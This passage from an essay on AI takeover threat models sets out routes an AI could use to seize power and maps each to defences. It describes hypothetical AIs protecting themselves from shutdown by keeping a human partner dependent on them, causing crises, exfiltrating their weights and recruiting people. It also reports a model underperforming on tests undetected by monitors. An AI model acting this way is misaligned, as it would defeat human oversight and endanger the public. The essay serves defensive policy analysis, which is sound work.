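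Partners can also betray each other. Once the AI has won the dictator's war, he may decide he no longer needs it and send soldiers to unplug the servers. The AI could protect itself by keeping him dependent on it, for example by supplying daily advice instead of a weapon he can keep.

The dictator has more to fear from the AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that deals are stable when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, so a deal between an AI and humans would probably hold only until the AI could take over. The dictator might understand this and still accept. If he expects to be in prison by the end of the year without the AI's help, he may prefer an even chance that it will betray him in ten years. His supporters have less reason to go along, because an AI that can replace opponents can replace them too. A defence minister who realises this may decide to stop the plan while he still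 commands an army.

The last objection is that takeovers depend on crises that nobody controls. Lenin spent most of 1900 to 1917 abroad, and might have died there if the First World War hadn't wrecked the Russian state. Pizarro arrived as the Inca civil war was ending. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, help to cause one, or back so many people that some of them would be in the right place when one came. It also predicts that AI itself will cause turmoil, for example through mass unemployment.

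Waiting may be harder for an AI than the essay suggests. Lenin could wait until 1917 for his opportunity, but an AI's maker might replace it long before a crisis came. An AI that had escaped could wait longer, though it would have to keep paying for servers while newer models surpassed it. If it needed a crisis and none came in time, it would have to cause one, and a proxy in high office could do that far more easily than an AI on rented servers.

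## What each route implies for defence

Some defences target a step that several routes share. For example, a general who can't start a coup alone is less useful to an AI, however it wins him over. Other defences close only one route, so the AI can still try another. The table lists the main measures for each route, and its fourth row covers AIs that have ordinary skill but act in large numbers.

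| Route | Where people can stop it | Measures | Who must act | State in late 2026 | Do they help if the AI takes another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Before a persuaded person's decision takes effect | Manipulation tests; disclosure that one is talking to an AI; a second person's approval for grave decisions | AI companies, lawmakers, heads of institutions | Tests are exploratory; the EU requires disclosure | Second approval does; the others help little |
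| Hacking | At the flaw in the software, or before the damage becomes lasting | Faster patching; protection of model weights; manual fallbacks | Software makers, AI companies, operators of infrastructure | Companies set security levels for weights; fallbacks vary widely | Weight protection and fallbacks do; patching helps little |
| Research | When somebody has to make the invention | Screening of synthesis orders and laboratory customers | Suppliers, governments | Largely voluntary | Only if that route also needs a laboratory |
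| Many copies | When the copies need computers | Checks on customers who rent a lot of computing power | Cloud companies, governments | Patchy | Yes, unless the AI already has servers |
| Hired help | When an account opens or money moves | Identity checks; a duty to say who is commissioning a task | Labour platforms, payment companies, lawmakers | Payment companies check customers; rules for labour platforms focus on workers | Partly, since other routes also need money |
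| Conviction | Before a sympathiser can act alone | Companion design; insider-risk programmes | AI companies | Both exist, but are new or uneven | Insider programmes do; companion design helps little |
| Powerful partners | Before one person can command enough force | Divided authority; audits for secret loyalties; whistleblower protection | Governments, armed forces, AI companies | Some whistleblower law; few rules for military AI | Yes, including against human plotters |

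### Persuasion and grave decisions

Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it manipulates people, but such tests can't measure the harm that matters most. Researchers can't ethically do participants serious harm, and a short experiment can't reproduce a year of daily advice to a minister. Akbulut and colleagues also found differences between countries, so a reassuring result in Britain may not hold in India.

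A simpler defence is to require disclosure. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This would help a courier who wouldn't knowingly work for an AI, but not a minister who already knows that her adviser is one. In Tomaino's experiments, people also argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. And an escaped AI would have no reason to obey the rule.

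Requiring a second person to approve grave decisions protects against bribery, blackmail and infatuation alike, because it doesn't depend on why the first official agreed. If an AI has a 30% chance of winning over any one official and needs two who decide independently, its chance falls to 9%. However, two officials who read the same AI's summaries aren't independent, so the second needs another source of information.

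Many institutions apply the rule to junior staff but not to leaders. It takes more than one American officer to launch a nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone's approval. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out handing the decision to a machine, but it would still allow a decision by a leader whom an AI had misled.

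### Patches, weights and manual controls

Faster patching makes break-ins harder. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, although most of the law's other duties start in December 2027. Patching is most useful for specific systems that an AI would need, such as a weapons command, because an AI that only needs somewhere to run can look for unpatched computers.

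Protecting a model's weights keeps criminals from stealing it and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous ability, based on a scale from RAND. A model that could greatly assist serious cyberattacks needs "level 2+", which may include a team that looks for insider threats. A model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost, needs level 4. Google DeepMind recommends a lower level for hacking partly because defenders can automate their work too and stricter security would slow innovation.

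It adds that these recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them. Even then, they provide only a limited delay, because models that anyone can download catch up within months.

Manual fallbacks let people keep water, electricity and hospitals going when the computers fail, whether the cause is an AI, a criminal or a storm. They need staff who have practised, because a crew that last closed a breaker by hand ten years ago will be slow. A company has little reason to pay for a skill it almost never uses, so governments would probably have to require the training or pay for it.

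### What laboratories sell, and to whom

An AI without a laboratory has to send its designs to somebody who has one. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer is a genuine laboratory. Many large suppliers do both voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025.

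Screening an order works only if somebody can recognise it as dangerous. This is a serious weakness against the machine in Yudkowsky's laboratory story, because nobody has seen one before. Checking the customer is more useful there, because a supplier can refuse a buyer who has no laboratory and no plausible project, even if the supplier doesn't understand what the order is for.

These checks would do little against an AI that takes over without inventing anything. But they make it harder for people to cause mass casualties, with or without an AI's help, so they are worth having even if the research route turns out to be impossible. Other measures are also available. Axios mentions a RAND report with nine ways to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons.

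### Checks on customers, employers and payments

Running many copies of an AI takes many computers, and cloud companies could check who is renting them. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks in January 2024, but only for foreign customers. An AI that had a person rent the computers for it would pass an identity check, so a cloud company would also have to ask whether the customer's business could plausibly need that much computing. Neither check helps if the AI is still running on its maker's servers or if a government hosts it.

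There seems to be no law written specifically for websites where AI agents hire people. The general laws that may apply are mostly about the worker or the platform:

- EU tax rules require platforms to collect and report the identity and income of people who sell personal services through them. They don't require the same for the customer.
- The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to bring into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make decisions such as closing a worker's account. It restricts the platform's own algorithms and doesn't address a customer that is an AI.
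- The AI Act's disclosure rule should cover an agent that messages a worker, but it falls on the company that supplied the agent. The worker has no easy way to find out which company that was.

Payment is better regulated, since banks and payment companies in most countries have to verify their customers. But they verify the person who opened the account, who may be acting for somebody else. In March 2025 the US Treasury made this harder to discover by exempting American companies from having to report their real owners.

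Requiring disclosure of who is commissioning a task would partly defend against an AI that works through willing people. Every AI agent that hires people would need a legally responsible person or company, and the platform would verify who that is and tell the worker. The AI could still find people to lend it their names, but each would be one more person who might reveal what it was doing. Limiting how many workers one account can hire would force the AI to find more people to lend their names.

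The duty would deter some small customers, since somebody who wants a photograph of a glacier for $10 won't fill in many forms, and workers in poor countries may lack the documents that platforms ask for. Lawmakers could reserve the strictest checks for tasks such as leasing buildings or delivering unmarked parcels. The larger problem is that an AI can recruit elsewhere. Russia's intelligence services found their saboteurs on Telegram, where a duty on labour platforms wouldn't apply. The duty would still deny an AI the easiest place to find workers, and it would also protect workers from ordinary criminals.

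### Attachment and insiders

Companies can design chatbots that people like without encouraging dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says Astra shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users under 18, it also shouldn't engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI if people could mistake them for humans.

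These measures mainly benefit users. They are a weak defence against takeover, because companies earn more from customers who come back every day, which gives them a reason to resist the measures, and because affection is only one reason to side with an AI. For example, an engineer who has never used a companion app might side with an AI out of a belief that AIs have rights.

Screening an AI company's staff for such beliefs would be unfair and would work badly. Support for AI rights is common, so a test for it would flag many people, almost none of whom would ever break the law for an AI. Employees who held that view would also learn to hide it.

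Limiting what anyone can do alone protects against insiders without requiring a company to judge their motives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists approval by several people among the protections for unreleased model weights, so an engineer can't release a model alone. A company can also monitor staff for conduct, such as copying files without permission, rather than for their opinions. And it can give people who worry about AI welfare a legitimate way to raise their concerns, which makes acting in secret less attractive.

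### Keeping one person from commanding everything

Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups makes recommendations for AI developers and for governments. It asks developers to:

- write rules under which their models obey the law and refuse to help with coups or to build secret loyalties into other models;
- have several independent groups test whether the models follow those rules;
- audit models, training data and code for secret loyalties;
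- secure their systems even against their own senior executives;
- share information about what their models can do, and give several independent institutions access to the best ones.

Governments should require all this by law or through their contracts, and build enough technical expertise in the executive and the legislature to oversee AI projects. They should ban partisan use of government AI and buy military AI from more than one supplier. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The study also advises against merging AI development into one central project unless necessary to reduce other risks.

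Most of these measures would also obstruct an AI with aims of its own. A president who can't command the army's robots alone is less useful to such an AI as a proxy. Buying from several suppliers helps less, because the suppliers' models might go wrong together. Sharing access needn't conflict with protecting weights, because institutions can use a model through its maker's servers without holding a copy.

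A leader who wants power could try to remove these protections first. Forethought accepts this but argues that removing some of them takes more than one person, and that a leader may never think seriously about a coup without a clear opportunity. The protections have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup, because after that, the people whose approval is needed may benefit from not having them.

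Employees also need to be able to raise the alarm. California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly protects staff who work on managing such risks. A cleaner or an accountant who notices something strange may not be covered. The law also requires the state's emergency office to give the public a way to report serious AI incidents. That could help against several routes, because people who refused to help an AI would know where to report it.

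### What company frameworks measure

AI companies use safety frameworks to decide which models need extra protection. OpenAI's trial framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as well as hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. A model would have reached the "critical" level of persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests, which is close to the strong sense of superhuman persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had also said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium" risk.

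In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now covers an ability only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, something people couldn't have done in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and wrote that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other measures the company would take, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

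Experts disagreed about the new framework, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an online essay, objects strongly to dropping persuasion from it. OpenAI's reasoning is fairly convincing for influence operations, which build up slowly and which the company can detect while they are running. It is much less convincing for an AI with its own aims, because a ban on political campaigning, which restrains customers, does not stop a model from trying to win over the company's own engineers.

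The *Frontier Governance Framework* has since covered harmful manipulation again, because it follows the European code of practice, which requires companies to assess that risk. OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

Google DeepMind does have a threshold, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company calls it exploratory too, and recommends only level 2+ security for such a model because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Propaganda may work that slowly, but an engineer whom a model has persuaded to copy a file can do it in a minute. The threshold is also in the part of the framework about people misusing a model.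 For models that might act against their makers, Google DeepMind looks mainly at stealth, awareness of their situation and ability to do AI research.

| Ability | Google DeepMind's framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | One exploratory threshold | Not tracked since 2025 | A category without levels |
| Hacking | One threshold | Two thresholds | Three levels |
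| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Three levels |
| AI research | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Acquiring resources | None | Under study, without a threshold | An example in the highest level of loss of control |
| Recruiting people | None | None; social engineering is part of an ability under study | None |

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for recruiting people. The closest is "long-range autonomy", a research category in OpenAI's 2025 framework that covers the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Its description includes deceiving people when the plan requires it, but doesn't mention hiring them. In the governance framework, OpenAI mentions acquiring resources only at a level where the model already outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects. A model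 with the skill of a competent manager could acquire resources well before reaching that level.

OpenAI's own criteria may be one reason for the gap. People could already hire strangers online in 2021, so recruitment doesn't look new. A recruitment threshold might also be useless for deciding which models to release, because the fairly weak model that ran a shop in San Francisco has already hired staff. Tests could still usefully measure how large a team a model can manage without a company behind it, and at what size its mistakes expose it.

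The frameworks also depend on the companies' own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, describes the new version as an improvement but one with little accountability to anyone outside the company. Both frameworks let the companies take competitors' models into account. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

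### From a missing skill to safety

Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by working out the main foreseeable paths to serious harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. It accepts the risk of a model that is below every threshold, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm. People often make a cruder version of this argument, that a model can't cause a catastrophe because it isn't superhuman at persuasion.

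An AI's lack of superhuman persuasion rules out a catastrophe only if every workable plan needs that skill. Suppose an AI is trying to copy itself to an outside server. It could persuade an engineer to release it, break through the company's security, or pay an insider. If it is hopeless at persuasion, it can still try the other two plans. But all three need a server to receive the copy, so an AI that can't get one will fail whichever it chooses. Engineers who study how systems fail call this a "cut set", meaning a set of parts whose loss stops the whole system. We can infer safety from a missing skill when that skill is a cut set for the catastrophe in question.

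Every route requires some general abilities. A model that loses track of its task after an hour can't take over by itself, because every route takes much longer than that. If a person did the planning for it, the threat would be that person. The abilities required also depend on how severe the catastrophe is. While AI still needs people to run its power stations, a model can't kill everyone and keep running, but it might still be able to take over.

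Lacking a dangerous ability doesn't make a model safe when willing people or ordinary skill can replace that ability. A model far below the manipulation threshold can still recruit people through a job advertisement. A model that can't get past a website's check for automated sign-ups can pay someone to do it, and one that can't invent a weapon might find a general who already has weapons and is willing to help.

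A low test score may also be misleading. OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it.

OpenAI can no longer argue that its best models are safe to release because their hacking ability is limited. In 2025 it wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it that confidence. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later and now relies on safeguards.

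Those safeguards may also protect against other routes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online essay from 2025, points out that hacking was the only ability that triggered protection against a model with bad aims of its own. A model that was poor at hacking but good at managing people might not have triggered it. Astra is good enough at hacking to trigger the protection, but a future model with an unusual mix of skills might not be.

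### General measures

Alignment, meaning getting an AI to reliably do what people intend, would reduce the danger from every route, and so would limits on how fast companies develop AI. Societal resilience, such as food stocks, backup power and preparation for pandemics, reduces the damage whatever causes it.

General measures can reduce risk more than blocking the AI's best route, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI has three routes with independent chances of success of 30%, 25% and 20%. If it can try only one, it will choose the first. Blocking that route lowers its chance of success from 30% to 25%, because it switches to the second. A general measure that halves the chance of every route lowers it to 15%. If the AI can try all three, its chance of at least one success starts at 58%. Blocking the best route reduces this to 40%, and halving all three reduces it to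 about 33%.

General measures can also work against routes that nobody has thought of. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that it is hopeless to defend only against moves that defenders can describe in detail. The argument is strong if the opponent is a superintelligence, which would look for a move the defenders had not listed.

OpenAI slowed its development in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Concern about hacking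 prompted these steps, but they would also help against a model trying to recruit people.

Two weeks isn't long enough to train repair crews or pass a law, and a company that paused for two years would probably lose its lead to one that didn't. Limits on development need agreement between rivals, and between countries that don't trust each other. Nobody can yet verify alignment, so if a government relied on it alone and the developers were mistaken, no other defence would be left. One company's success at alignment also wouldn't fix the models that people have already downloaded.

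Measures against single routes are less ambitious, but many are available now and don't require anyone to solve alignment. Closing one route also forces the AI to change its plans, which slows it down and gives its opponents another chance to notice it. For example, an AI that can't hack its way out may have to approach people, who can report it, and one that can't hire anonymously needs people to act as fronts.

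Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2025 for making the world harder to attack. He was replying to AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which misaligned AIs take over and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Buterin wanted to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than rely on a central system for hunting down attackers, since a powerful AI could turn that system against people. He thought that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install air filters and sensors in buildings.

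Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all day. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, even if weaker ones aren't. A commenter under his post adds that AI would build the new defences, so if all the best AIs were working together against people, they could build them badly or not at all.

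Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coups study, suggested that a company could check its AI by asking it for the fifty most promising defences and asking human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that this would settle anything, because people would disagree about which ideas were excellent, and an AI could enthusiastically support every project except the ones that would stop it. He concedes that the check would have more effect if everyone at the company already distrusted the AI.

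The disputed problem arises only for defences that people need an advanced AI to design or build. Installing air filters in every building might require one if the world had only a few years to do it. People can require a second signature to release a model, or keep repair crews who can close a breaker by hand, without an advanced AI.
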